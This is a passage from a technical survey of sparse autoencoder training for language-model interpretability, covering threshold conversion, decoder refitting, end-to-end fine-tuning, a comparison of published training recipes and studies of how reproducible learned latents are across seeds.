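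A BatchTopK SAE converted to a fixed threshold closely matches the original if the cutoff, the smallest value kept, varies little between batches. This is likely with large shuffled batches. A batch of 4,096 tokens with k = 32 keeps 131,072 values, so a few unusual tokens hardly change the cutoff. However, a fixed threshold doesn't force L0 to equal k, and the average L0 could drift on text unlike the training data. The cutoff also changes as the weights change, so the threshold should be estimated at the end of training or later. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* uses statistics gathered during training. SAELens automatically saves BatchTopK SAEs with a fixed threshold.

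A BatchTopK SAE with free column lengths needs this conversion before the rescaling described above. The rescaling then gives each latent its own threshold, θ‖v_i‖, and doesn't change the output.

A BatchTopK SAE converted to JumpReLU has one threshold for all latents, whereas a trained JumpReLU SAE learns a separate threshold for each. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the BatchTopK threshold was much higher than typical JumpReLU thresholds and fell as L0 rose, while the JumpReLU thresholds rose and became more spread out. They suspect that the rise partly offsets encoder biases, which also increased with L0. They take the wider spread as support for the idea that JumpReLU works better at high L0 because each latent can learn its own threshold. A shared threshold can be too high for some latents and too low for others, and averaging over more batches doesn't fix that.

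### Refitting the decoder without the penalty

Some penalty shapes avoid shrinkage during training. For SAEs that already have it, *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* (Wright and Sharkey, 2024) tests a repair that resembles a known remedy in statistics, which uses an L1 penalty to choose which variables matter and then refits their sizes without the penalty.

Researchers trained SAEs with 2,048 latents on the 512-dimensional residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia 70M. They then inserted a scale factor for each latent between the encoder and the decoder, removed the sparsity penalty and trained selected parts of the SAE on 100 million tokens. Most variants converged within 20–30 million tokens.

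Every variant that trained the encoder made the SAEs much less sparse, as expected, because without a penalty training can activate extra latents whenever they lower the error. Freezing the encoder fixes which latents fire on each token, so L0 can't change. The table shows the variant that refits the decoder. Perplexity is the exponential of the average next-token loss, and was about 38 without an SAE. The length ratio is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the activation.

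| Layer | L0 | Squared error before | Squared error after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Length ratio before | Length ratio after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 0.0159 | 0.0154 | 93.8 | 78.8 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 17 | 0.0270 | 0.0257 | 76.2 | 69.5 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 46 | 0.0431 | 0.0379 | 85.3 | 75.2 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 39 | 0.0507 | 0.0454 | 85.1 | 75.7 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
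| 5 | 50 | 0.0645 | 0.0582 | 67.6 | 61.8 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 81 | 0.1167 | 0.1024 | 73.2 | 61.3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On average, the squared error fell by 9% and the extra perplexity by 24%. Training only the scale factors reduced them by 6% and 16%. That version is safer for interpretation because it leaves the firing pattern and direction of every latent unchanged.

Refitting the decoder probably corrects more than shrinkage. Layer 6 improved the most on both measures, even though it had almost no shrinkage before refitting. Refitting also changes the direction of the decoder columns, and the change was largest for weak, frequently firing latents.

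The length ratio can be below one even when no shrinkage remains. If a reconstruction points 20 degrees away from the activation, the error is smallest when the reconstruction is cos 20° ≈ 0.94 times as long as the activation. Wright and Sharkey attribute the remaining gap in layers 1 to 5 to missing features and to encoder errors that the decoder can't undo.

A simpler repair would add the same constant back to every active latent. If the loss divides the squared error by d, an isolated latent should come out too small by λd/2, however often it fires. In an experiment with λ = 0.002, this predicts a shortfall of about 0.51. The corrections needed in that experiment were almost unrelated to how strongly a latent fired, but they were larger for frequent latents than for rare ones (a correlation of 0.57 with the logarithm of the firing rate). One constant would therefore be wrong for many latents.

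The repair leaves several errors in place:

- **Missed firings.** A latent that stayed silent because its feature was too weak still has a value of zero, and no scale factor changes that.
- **False firings.** Suppose a latent has value 1 on two tokens, but its feature has size 1 on one and is absent on the other. The scale that minimises the error is 0.5, which is wrong on both. Wright and Sharkey call this regression dilution and expect it to be worse for rare features, where a larger share of the firings are accidents.
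- **Dead latents.** Latents that almost never fired hardly changed.

After the repair, perplexity was still 61–79, far above the original 38. Similarly, when Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues corrected the values of finished ReLU SAEs, most of the gap to Gated SAEs remained. Wright and Sharkey's dictionaries were small, and the benefit could differ in larger ones. Anthropic did no fine-tuning in its April 2024 recipe but thought this kind of fine-tuning might help.

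### A last stage on the language model's predictions

Squared error treats all directions in the activation alike, although the language model's predictions depend on some much more than others. End-to-end training, which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a KL divergence term that measures how much the next-token probabilities change when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation. Computing this term requires running the language model twice and backpropagating through it.

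Karvonen's *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* restricts this to the last 25 million tokens of training. The loss for this stage, to which a ReLU SAE still adds its sparsity penalty, is

```
L  =  ½ ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α KL )        α = ‖x − x̂‖² / (KL + 10⁻⁸)
```

with both losses averaged over the batch. If the squared error is 2 and the KL divergence is 0.01, α is 200 and the total is ½ (2 + 2) = 2. The total always equals the squared error, so the sparsity coefficient and any auxiliary loss keep roughly the same relative weight as before. A fixed α would need retuning, since the ratio between the two losses ranged from 50 to 1,000 across models, layers and normalizations.

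Training has to treat α as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise α KL would equal the squared error, and the KL term would only repeat the squared error's gradient. With α held constant, a 1% fall in the KL divergence lowers the loss as much as a 1% fall in the squared error.

Unlike Wright and Sharkey, Karvonen trains the encoder too. The L1 penalty or the top-k rule stays in place, so activations remain sparse. The learning rate starts at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and falls linearly to zero, and Karvonen found this decay important. In ReLU SAEs, L0 still drifted somewhat, so Karvonen used a simple controller that changed λ by 0.1% at every step to hold L0 at its target.

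The short stage closed 20–50% of the gap in next-token loss between the original language model and the one with the SAE inserted. On Gemma 2 2B, with about 65,000 latents and 500 million training tokens in total, SAEs trained this way matched or beat those trained fully end-to-end at k = 40, 80 and 160, and took about half as long to train. At k = 20 they did worse and hadn't converged, so very sparse SAEs may need a longer stage or a different learning rate. All the runs in this comparison used unshuffled activations, which may have made the squared-error phase less effective.

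The compute saving can be much larger when several SAEs share one set of activations. Karvonen estimates that collecting activations for six SAEs at a middle layer takes up to 48 times as much compute in end-to-end training as in ordinary training. If only 5% of the tokens need that much, the average compute per token is 0.95 + 0.05 × 48 = 3.35 times the ordinary amount.

The improvement seems to come from correcting something simple. A rank-2 update to the SAE's weights, which can change each weight matrix along only two directions, gave more than half of the improvement. A small extra layer after the SAE gave about 60% of it, but adding such a layer to an SAE that had already gone through the full stage gave little further improvement. The stage also helped TopK SAEs, which don't have shrinkage, so shrinkage can't be the whole explanation.

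The KL term can't fully replace the squared-error term. Training on the KL term alone gave almost the same next-token loss but a much larger squared error, since many different activations lead to similar predictions.

Fine-tuning improved predictions but did not consistently improve the latents. Karvonen fine-tuned ReLU and TopK SAEs from SAEBench for 15 million tokens. The ReLU SAEs got better at identifying concepts with single latents and at changing one attribute of an entity while preserving others, but worse at removing spurious correlations. The TopK SAEs changed less, and mostly in the opposite direction, getting better at removing spurious correlations and worse at separating attributes. Karvonen suggests that ReLU SAEs have more to gain because their reconstructions start out worse.

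Much of the reconstruction error also remains after this stage. Researchers who trace a computation through SAE latents therefore still need an extra term for this error, and that term is often among the most important contributors. For a BatchTopK SAE, the threshold has to be re-estimated afterwards because the stage changes the pre-activations. Descriptions of what each latent detects may also need checking, since both the encoder and the decoder change.

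McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, used this method on a select few of their SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models. Their version adds a weight β for the KL term:

```
L  =  ( ‖x − x̂‖² + α β KL ) / (1 + β)
```

Setting β to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1 gives Karvonen's loss.

### Moving an SAE to a chat model

Training a base language model further to make it a chat model changes its activations, but an SAE trained on the base model often still works. On the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, Lieberum and colleagues found that base-model SAEs raised the loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the chat model itself, though their normalized error was worse. The researchers suggest that chat training mostly reweights existing features and adds a few new ones that matter little for predicting the next token.

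McDougall and colleagues fine-tune the base model's SAE on activations from the chat model's own replies to prompts from public datasets. They report that this converges faster than training from scratch and gives a more stable L0. It also makes the two SAEs directly comparable, because each chat-model latent starts as a particular latent of the base-model SAE.

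## Complete published recipes compared

An ablation usually changes one setting at a time, but a new run needs a value for every setting. The table compares seven published recipes in order of date. Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) released in December 2025 for its Gemma 3 models, represents the recent large releases. *SynthSAEBench* trains several kinds of SAE, and its column covers three of them.

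The table omits settings marked with a dash. "None listed" means that the published description names no such setting.

| | Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Anthropic, April 2024 | Gao and colleagues, 2024 | Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 (Gemma Scope) | Anthropic, January 2025 | McDougall and colleagues, 2025 (Gemma Scope 2) | *SynthSAEBench*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | JumpReLU | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, ReLU |
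| Input scaling | — | One constant, mean norm √d | Per-token LayerNorm, then length 1 | One constant, mean squared norm 1 | One constant, mean norm √d | One constant, mean squared norm 1 | None listed |
| Starting weights | — | Columns of length about 0.1, encoder = transpose | Columns of length 1, encoder parallel and rescaled | Columns of length 1, encoder = transpose | Entries within ±1/√d, encoder = transpose × d/m | Columns of length 1, encoder = transpose | JumpReLU: columns of length 0.5 |
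| Starting biases and thresholds | Decoder bias at geometric median | Both biases zero | Decoder bias at geometric median | Both biases zero, θ = 0.001 | Decoder bias zero, encoder bias from data, log θ = 0.1 | Both biases zero, θ = 0.001 | JumpReLU: θ = 1 |
| Penalty | L1 | L1 weighted by column length, λ = 5 | None | L0, bandwidth 0.001 | tanh, λ = 10–20, bandwidth 2 | Quadratic L0 and a frequency penalty, bandwidth 0.001 | L1 or L0, λ steered to a target L0; none for BatchTopK |
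| Penalty schedule | — | λ rises over first 5% | None | λ rises over 10,000 steps | λ rises over whole run | λ rises over 50,000 steps | L1: λ rises over first third; L0: no ramp |
| Dead-latent method | Resampling | None | AuxK | None listed | Pre-act loss | None listed | AuxK for BatchTopK |
| Optimizer | Adam | Adam, β₁ = 0.9, clipping at 1 | Adam, β₁ = 0.9, ε = 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰, weight averaging | Adam, β₁ = 0 | Adam, β₁ = 0.9, clipping at 1 | Adam, β₁ = 0 | Adam, β₁ = 0.9 |
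| Learning rate | No warmup | 5 × 10⁻⁵, to zero over last 20% | Scaled with 1/√m, constant | 7 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000-step warmup | 2 × 10⁻⁴, to zero over last 20% | 7 × 10⁻⁵, 1,000-step warmup | 3 × 10⁻⁴, to zero over last third |
| Batch size (tokens) | — | 2,048 or 4,096 | 131,072 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Length | At least 100,000 steps | 200,000 steps | 40 billion tokens for the largest SAE | 4–16 billion tokens | Varies with size | — | 200 million samples |

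The "no warmup" entry for 2023 comes from the post *my best guess at the important tricks for training 1l saes*, which says its own learning-rate warmup was not in Anthropic's paper.

### What has become common and what has gone

All seven recipes use Adam. The five from April 2024 to Gemma Scope 2 also use transpose initialization, sometimes rescaled. Gao and colleagues published this initialization at about the same time as Anthropic and describe Anthropic's version as concurrent work, so it didn't spread only by one laboratory copying another.

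Most recipes with a sparsity penalty now raise λ gradually. Scaling the whole dataset by one constant is also more common than normalizing each token separately. The *SynthSAEBench* data have a mean norm of 28, close to the √768 ≈ 27.7 that Anthropic's convention calls for, so they need no rescaling.

No main recipe after 2023 uses resampling, and none of the seven uses ghost gradients. *SynthSAEBench* includes the L1 penalty only as one of several architectures it compares. Decode Research labels L1, Gated and TopK SAEs "legacy" in its SAELens guide and recommends BatchTopK or JumpReLU.

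Starting the decoder bias at the geometric median has also become less common, but the evidence for dropping this step is weaker. The recipes that start the bias at zero were developed on language models, where Simon and colleagues found that centering matters least.

### What still differs

The three JumpReLU recipes from Google and Anthropic use three different penalties. McDougall and colleagues replace the plain L0 penalty in Gemma Scope with one that is smallest at a chosen target L*:

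```
penalty  =  λ × (2 / L*) × (L0 − L*)²
```

This penalty pushes L0 toward the target from either side. McDougall and colleagues say the factor 2/L* makes the gradient roughly match the plain L0 penalty's when L0 is twice the target. With the formula as printed, the slope there is 4λ, and it equals the plain penalty's slope, λ, at 1.25 times the target. A λ carried over from a plain L0 penalty will therefore probably need retuning.

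Gemma Scope 2 adds a second penalty, which applies to latents that fire too often, and a Matryoshka loss, which requires each nested subset of the dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. Its ramp for λ is five times as long as the first Gemma Scope's.

Google sets Adam's β₁ to 0, while the other laboratories use 0.9, and Stevens finds no clear consensus. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer suite of JumpReLU SAEs for three of Alibaba's Qwen3 chat models and promise to release the code and weights in the following months. Like Google, they use β₁ = 0 and a bandwidth of 0.001, but their learning rate is 2 × 10⁻⁴ and their batches contain 20,480 tokens. Their λ reaches full strength after 2,000 steps, compared with 10,000 in Gemma Scope, but both ramps cover about 41 million tokens because their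 batches are five times as large.

Learning rates in the table range from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁴, and dictionary size, m, may explain part of the spread. *SynthSAEBench* uses the highest rate on the smallest dictionary, 4,096 latents. Scaling that rate by the 1/√m rule from Gao and colleagues gives 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 131,072 latents, close to Anthropic's April 2024 default of 5 × 10⁻⁵. The match could be a coincidence, since the two recipes differ in data, batch size and penalty.

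Run lengths vary the most. The next table converts each budget into steps and tokens per latent. It includes the main runs in *Size Doesn't Matter*, which trained BatchTopK SAEs on Qwen3-8B.

| Run | Latents | Tokens | Steps | Tokens per latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April 2024 | 131,072 | 819 million | 200,000 | 6,250 |
| Gao and colleagues, largest | 16 million | 40 billion | 305,000 | 2,400 |
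| Gemma Scope, narrowest | 16,384 | 4 billion | 977,000 | 244,000 |
| Gemma Scope, widest | 1 million | 16 billion | 3.9 million | 15,000 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 4,096 | 200 million | 195,000 | 49,000 |
| *Size Doesn't Matter* | 65,536 | 500 million | 244,000 | 7,600 |

Outside Gemma Scope, the recipes use between 195,000 and 305,000 training steps, but their token counts vary by a factor of 200. Gemma Scope's narrow SAEs were trained on about 100 times as many tokens per latent as Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. A setting that worked for Gemma Scope may therefore fail for the larger SAE simply because it had far less data per latent.

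For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB of activations to disk so that they could train SAEs with different values of λ on the same data. They estimate that storing the activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

The recipes also treat unusual tokens differently. Lieberum and colleagues leave out start-of-text and end-of-text markers, while Gao and colleagues keep the first position and rely on per-token normalization. Combining one recipe's optimizer settings with another's data pipeline can bring back outliers that the first recipe handled.

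### One run from start to finish

Anthropic's April 2024 defaults are simple enough to follow through a whole run. With batches of 4,096 tokens, 200,000 steps make 819 million tokens.

| Step | Tokens seen | λ | Learning rate | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Only the reconstruction error trains the SAE |
| 2,441 | 10 million | 1.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | A latent can first count as dead |
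| 10,000 | 41 million | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | λ reaches full strength |
| 160,000 | 655 million | 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | The learning rate starts to fall |
| 180,000 | 737 million | 5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | The learning rate is at half its default |
| 197,559 | 809 million | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | The last 10 million tokens begin |
| 200,000 | 819 million | 5 | 0 | Training ends |

During the ramp, λ grows by 0.0005 per step. λ and the learning rate then stay constant for 150,000 steps, three quarters of the run. At the end of training, a latent counts as dead if it did not activate during the last 10 million tokens, when the learning rate is already below a tenth of its default. Anthropic then rescales the decoder columns to length one.

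The λ ramp and the learning-rate decay each take a fixed share of the run, so a shorter run shortens both. Halving the batch size to 2,048 leaves both schedules at the same steps but halves the tokens, so λ reaches full strength after 20 million tokens.

Over the same 200,000 steps, the January 2025 schedule with a final λ of 20 would raise λ to only 1 by step 10,000 and 16 by step 160,000, when the learning rate starts to fall.

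Changing the length of a run can also change its sparsity. Anthropic reports cases where training for twice as long with half as many latents changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but lowered L0 by 30%. Someone who adapts the timeline to a different budget should therefore recheck L0, because λ = 5 may not give the same sparsity.

### Choices that nobody ablated

Anthropic says in both its recipes that it did not ablate every decision, and in 2024 it thought some simplifications were probably possible. It generally welcomed changes that consistently lowered the loss by at least 1%, or that simplified the setup at roughly equal loss. Anthropic says this work aimed only to lower the loss, which is not the team's ultimate objective.

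Lieberum and colleagues swept the bandwidth but did not systematically test how thoroughly activations need to be shuffled. They shuffled activations in blocks of about a million and suspected that a perfect shuffle would not significantly improve results. McDougall and colleagues kept the shuffling method, bandwidth and learning rate for Gemma Scope 2, so its agreement with the first Gemma Scope on these settings is weak evidence that they are best.

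*A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs* releases SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 750 million tokens. It largely did not optimize their hyperparameters and suggests that a better learning rate and more tokens could improve them.

Gao and colleagues published the most ablations of the seven, covering AuxK, the initial weights, the encoder bias and decoder normalization, but they did not try simpler rules for scaling the encoder at initialization. The JumpReLU settings in *SynthSAEBench* were tuned for synthetic data, so they are a poor choice for a language model.

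### What the libraries use

Many researchers take their settings from a library such as SAELens, which defaults to Adam with a constant learning rate and to k = 100 for TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The SAELens tutorial adds the schedules from Anthropic's April 2024 recipe but shortens the run to 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or 123 million tokens. λ reaches 5 at step 1,500, after 6 million tokens, and the learning rate starts to fall at step 24,000. The tutorial trains an SAE with 16,384 latents on a one-layer model, so its run length is a poor guide for larger models.

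*Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) also uses 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a coefficient of 5 and a 1,500-step ramp, but for JumpReLU SAEs. Each run took about three hours on one GPU. For JumpReLU SAEs with Google's original L0 penalty, Decode Research recommends at least 2 billion tokens, about 16 times as many. This advice may not apply, because the paper lists an L1 coefficient and it's unclear which penalty its SAEs used.

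SAELens offers two JumpReLU setups, and the example for each differs from its source. Decode Research finds the version with Anthropic's tanh penalty easier to train. The example for that version sets λ to 5, while Anthropic suggests 10 to 20. Anthropic's formulas initialize the logarithm of each threshold to 0.1, which gives a threshold of e^0.1 ≈ 1.1. The SAELens example initializes the threshold itself to 0.1, which may be what Anthropic meant too.

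The example with Google's penalty uses a bandwidth of 0.01 on activations of mean norm √d. For the example's d of 1,024, Gemma Scope's bandwidth would be about 0.03 on that scale, roughly three times as wide. Decode Research advises a wider bandwidth if L0 doesn't fall by the end of training, the problem Lieberum and colleagues saw when their bandwidth was too narrow.

*Size Doesn't Matter* used training code from Samuel Marks's group's dictionary_learning library. The paper says its recipe matches that of Gao and colleagues apart from BatchTopK and the way it scores latents. The AuxK weight of 1/32 and the 10-million-token threshold for calling a latent dead do match, but the batch size is 2,048 instead of 131,072. Ten million tokens therefore take 4,883 steps instead of 76, so AuxK starts to help a silent latent after many more optimizer updates.

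OpenMOSS, whose library recommends starting values computed from the data, still uses TopK in its example configuration, with k = 64 and 8d latents.

The settings of an existing SAE for a particular language model may be a better starting point than any library's defaults. SAEs trained with SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face come with a configuration file that lists every training setting, and Decode Research suggests copying those values. It also warns that SAEs often train poorly in bfloat16, although Lieberum and colleagues found that running trained SAEs in that format did no harm.

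## Seeds, benchmarks and whether lower loss means better latents

Many ablations train one SAE per setting and compare reconstruction error, L0 or loss recovered. This comparison can mislead if two runs with identical settings differ as much as two runs with different settings, or if the SAE with the lower loss has worse latents.

### A ranking from a one-layer model

The informal one-layer experiments behind much of the early advice on resampling and warmup also produced a ranking of what matters most: dictionary size, resampling, warming up the learning rate at the start and after each resampling, the learning rate itself, and shuffling. Resampling came second because there was a jump in loss recovered at almost every resampling point, with only a brief rise in L0. Shuffling came last because the unshuffled runs did no worse.

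The order is the researcher's best guess. Most runs lasted 245 million tokens, compared with 20 billion in Anthropic's 2023 work, and some stopped early. The test set had only 100 short sequences, and nobody checked whether the latents were interpretable. The top item, a larger dictionary, also differs from the rest because it requires more compute.

Resampling's rank probably depended on the rest of the recipe, since later recipes don't use it. A ranking made by removing one component at a time is valid only for the starting setup.

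Random seeds seem to have little effect on the loss. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed at three layers, though it compared only two seeds. On the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, the spread across five seeds was too small to see on the plots for most kinds of SAE. A clear difference in loss between two settings is therefore probably real even if it comes from single runs, but the latents are much less repeatable across seeds.

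### Two seeds, two dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs, each with 32,768 latents, on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M. The two training runs used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights.

Latents have no fixed order, so comparing two SAEs requires pairing up their latents. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They paired the latents once by encoder rows and once by decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. The two SAEs shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

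Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents had no match in any of the other eight SAEs. If every latent had the same 42% chance of a match in each new run, only about 1% would be unmatched after eight comparisons. So some latents recur in nearly every run and others almost never do.

A single run misses some latents that a person would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each latent and scored how well the description predicted where the latent fired. Latents shared between runs scored higher on average, but many found in only one run also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases and scored 0.865 out of 1, although its similarity to its counterpart in the other SAE was only 0.10.

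The overlap fell with larger dictionaries and larger k, and rose with longer training. SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, both ReLU and Gated, overlapped more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. These differences help explain why earlier studies found over 90% of latents shared on GPT-2, since those SAEs were smaller and used ReLU.

A shared seed can also make SAEs look more alike than they otherwise would. Google DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose warn that another group's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depends on the shared seed.

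### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured how often individual SAE latents recur across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the runs contain a match, and unstable if at most 5% do.

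The table shows their results for SAEs with an L0 of about 60. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of k at once.

| SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
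| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.3% | 9.7% |

The ranking by reconstruction is almost exactly the reverse of the ranking by stability. Raising k from 32 to 80 in a TopK SAE, with all else fixed, also increased the variance explained from 86.2% to 90.2% but lowered the stable share from 61.9% to 49.9%. Choosing by reconstruction alone would favour the less repeatable dictionary in both cases.

Longer training improves both measures, but the gains shrink. The unstable share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, while the stable share was still rising slowly.

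The unstable latents contribute little to reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random groups of latents, taking out four unstable latents for every stable one because unstable latents fire less often (on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44%). Removing the stable latents still harmed both the reconstruction and the language model's predictions far more. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings of words for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones. Stable latents more often responded to phrases and broader groups of meanings.

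If two seeds disagree about a latent, the SAE may still have found the right region of activation space. When several features lie in one plane, any pair of perpendicular directions in that plane describes it equally well, so different runs may settle on different pairs. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to one plane. Nearly every run recovered the 80, but the latents for the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs. In the GPT-2 SAEs, the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents also accurately described other runs' unstable latents. This supports the explanation, though Gerasimov and colleagues caution that it doesn't prove every unstable latent arises this way.

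They also used the 96 runs to build a more repeatable SAE. They pooled the decoder columns of several runs, removed near-duplicates, initialized a new SAE with the columns most likely to recur and trained it briefly. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary TopK SAE and did about as well on *SAEBench*, but the method requires training several SAEs first. The final training also moved some latents towards less repeatable directions, which suggests that those directions help reconstruction.

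### Consistency as a goal

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should prioritize agreement between runs and report it routinely. Their measure matches the decoder columns of two SAEs and averages the similarities of the matched pairs. They reached 0.80 with TopK SAEs on language-model activations, and found that matched latents had more similar descriptions in SAEs with higher agreement.

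An average similarity of 0.80 is not necessarily better than 42% of latents shared, because the average includes every pair, while the percentage counts only pairs above a cutoff. If half the pairs have a similarity of 0.97 and the other half 0.63, the average is 0.80, but only half pass a cutoff of 0.7.

The two groups also disagree about architecture. Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than standard L1 ones. Paulo and Belrose, who found the opposite, have suggested that different shares of dead latents may explain part of the conflict. Dead latents rarely match anything in another run, so an L1 SAE with many of them will look inconsistent for that reason alone.

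The best argument for measuring agreement across seeds is a control experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score highly, but hardly any latents were stable across seeds, so measuring agreement revealed a problem that couldn't be seen from the description scores.

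However, high agreement is not enough by itself. An SAE can be repeatable because it is too constrained to fit the data well, as the ReLU row in the table suggests. Brzozowski and Chung's constraint on each encoder row in aligned training is more promising because it improved both agreement and reconstruction at some sparsity levels. Agreement can also come from how researchers set up the comparison, which is the main criticism of archetypal SAEs.

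### Archetypal SAEs and their shared starting point

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tried to make dictionaries repeatable by building them out of the data. Each decoder column has to be a weighted average of real activations. Averaging over hundreds of millions of activations would take too much compute, so they first group the activations into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and use the cluster centres C:

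```
D = W C + Λ
```

Each row of D is one latent's decoder direction. The weights in each row of W are never negative and add up to one. If two centres are (4, 0) and (0, 2) and a latent's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, the weighted average is (3, 0.5). Λ is a small correction that lets each direction move a limited distance from its weighted average. Training changes W and Λ but leaves C fixed.

On the vision model DINOv2, Fel and colleagues measured agreement between runs of 0.927 for the version with the correction and 0.542 for a TopK SAE. The two explained almost the same share of the variance (89.3% and 89.5%). Two older methods that factorize the data matrix were equally repeatable but explained only 55% and 67% of the variance.

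*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) attributes this agreement to the starting weights. Every run uses the same cluster centres, and W starts as the identity matrix, so each latent begins exactly at one centre and all runs have identical decoders before training. The ordinary TopK SAEs in the comparison started from different random weights.

To separate the effect of the constraint from that of the initialization, they initialized the decoder of an ordinary TopK SAE with the same cluster centres. The table shows the average cosine distance between matched decoder columns from two runs (0 means identical) and the share of variance explained.

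| SAE | Distance, DINOv2 | Variance explained, DINOv2 | Distance, Pythia 160M | Variance explained, Pythia 160M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 57.3% | 0.200 | 93.7% |
| Archetypal, shared start | 0.243 | 54.2% | 0.170 | 75.8% |
| TopK, shared start | 0.068 | 57.0% | 0.112 | 91.4% |

The ordinary SAE with the shared initialization agreed more closely between runs than the archetypal SAE and reconstructed better, so the archetypal constraint wasn't needed for the agreement.

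They also gave archetypal SAEs different random starting weights in each run, sharing only the cluster centres. Over 50 million tokens on Pythia 160M, the average distance from each column to its nearest neighbour in the other run fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts it fell to 0.17, so the constraint slowed convergence. Brzozowski and Chung propose plotting this distance throughout training, because a low final value shows convergence only if the runs began far apart.

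Brzozowski and Chung also object to the measure itself. If the activations have a large mean, all the cluster centres lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, so their cosine similarity is high even if they differ in other ways. The average similarity between different centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and subtracting the mean brought both to about zero. Fel and colleagues say they standardized the activations, which would remove the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

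Copying the starting decoder alone reproduced the effect, which is strong evidence against the agreement claim. The evidence that the constraint slows convergence is weaker. Brzozowski and Chung tested one layer of one small language model, using 4,096 cluster centres instead of 32,000 and without tuning the settings. Their vision test used only images of rabbits.

Brzozowski and Chung leave open whether archetypal SAEs have other benefits. In one of Fel and colleagues' tests, each image combined four objects from a known set, and the SAE had as many latents as there were objects. Archetypal SAEs had a latent that detected a given object with 94–96% accuracy on average, compared with 80–83% for the ordinary kinds. But nobody has an SAE with exactly the right number of latents for a language model.

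Shared initialization is useful when two laboratories want to get the same dictionary, but it doesn't show that the data would lead independent runs to the same latents.

### Benchmarks that don't use the loss

Anthropic warned that its 2024 recipe aimed only to lower the loss, and that warning also applies to most of the ablations. Earlier that year, Anthropic's tanh penalty had improved the tradeoff between L0 and loss recovered but made latents harder to interpret.

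Karvonen and colleagues built *SAEBench* to test how useful an SAE is. Besides reconstruction, it covers sparse probing, feature absorption and how well automatic descriptions fit the latents. Other evaluations in the benchmark change latents and measure the effect, for example whether the change removes spurious correlations or makes the language model lose specific knowledge.

Better reconstruction doesn't always mean a better *SAEBench* score. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn to reconstruct the input from nested subsets of the dictionary, score well despite poor reconstruction. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to best fit what the previous choices left unexplained, reconstruct very well but score poorly.

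*SAEBench* is best suited to detecting large differences between SAEs. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso) reports that *SAEBench* scores vary a lot from run to run, so detecting a small improvement takes many seeds. The paper shows this for three of the evaluations, using SAEs with 16,384 latents at one layer of Gemma 2 2B. Some trends are clear there, but small differences between architectures are hard to judge.

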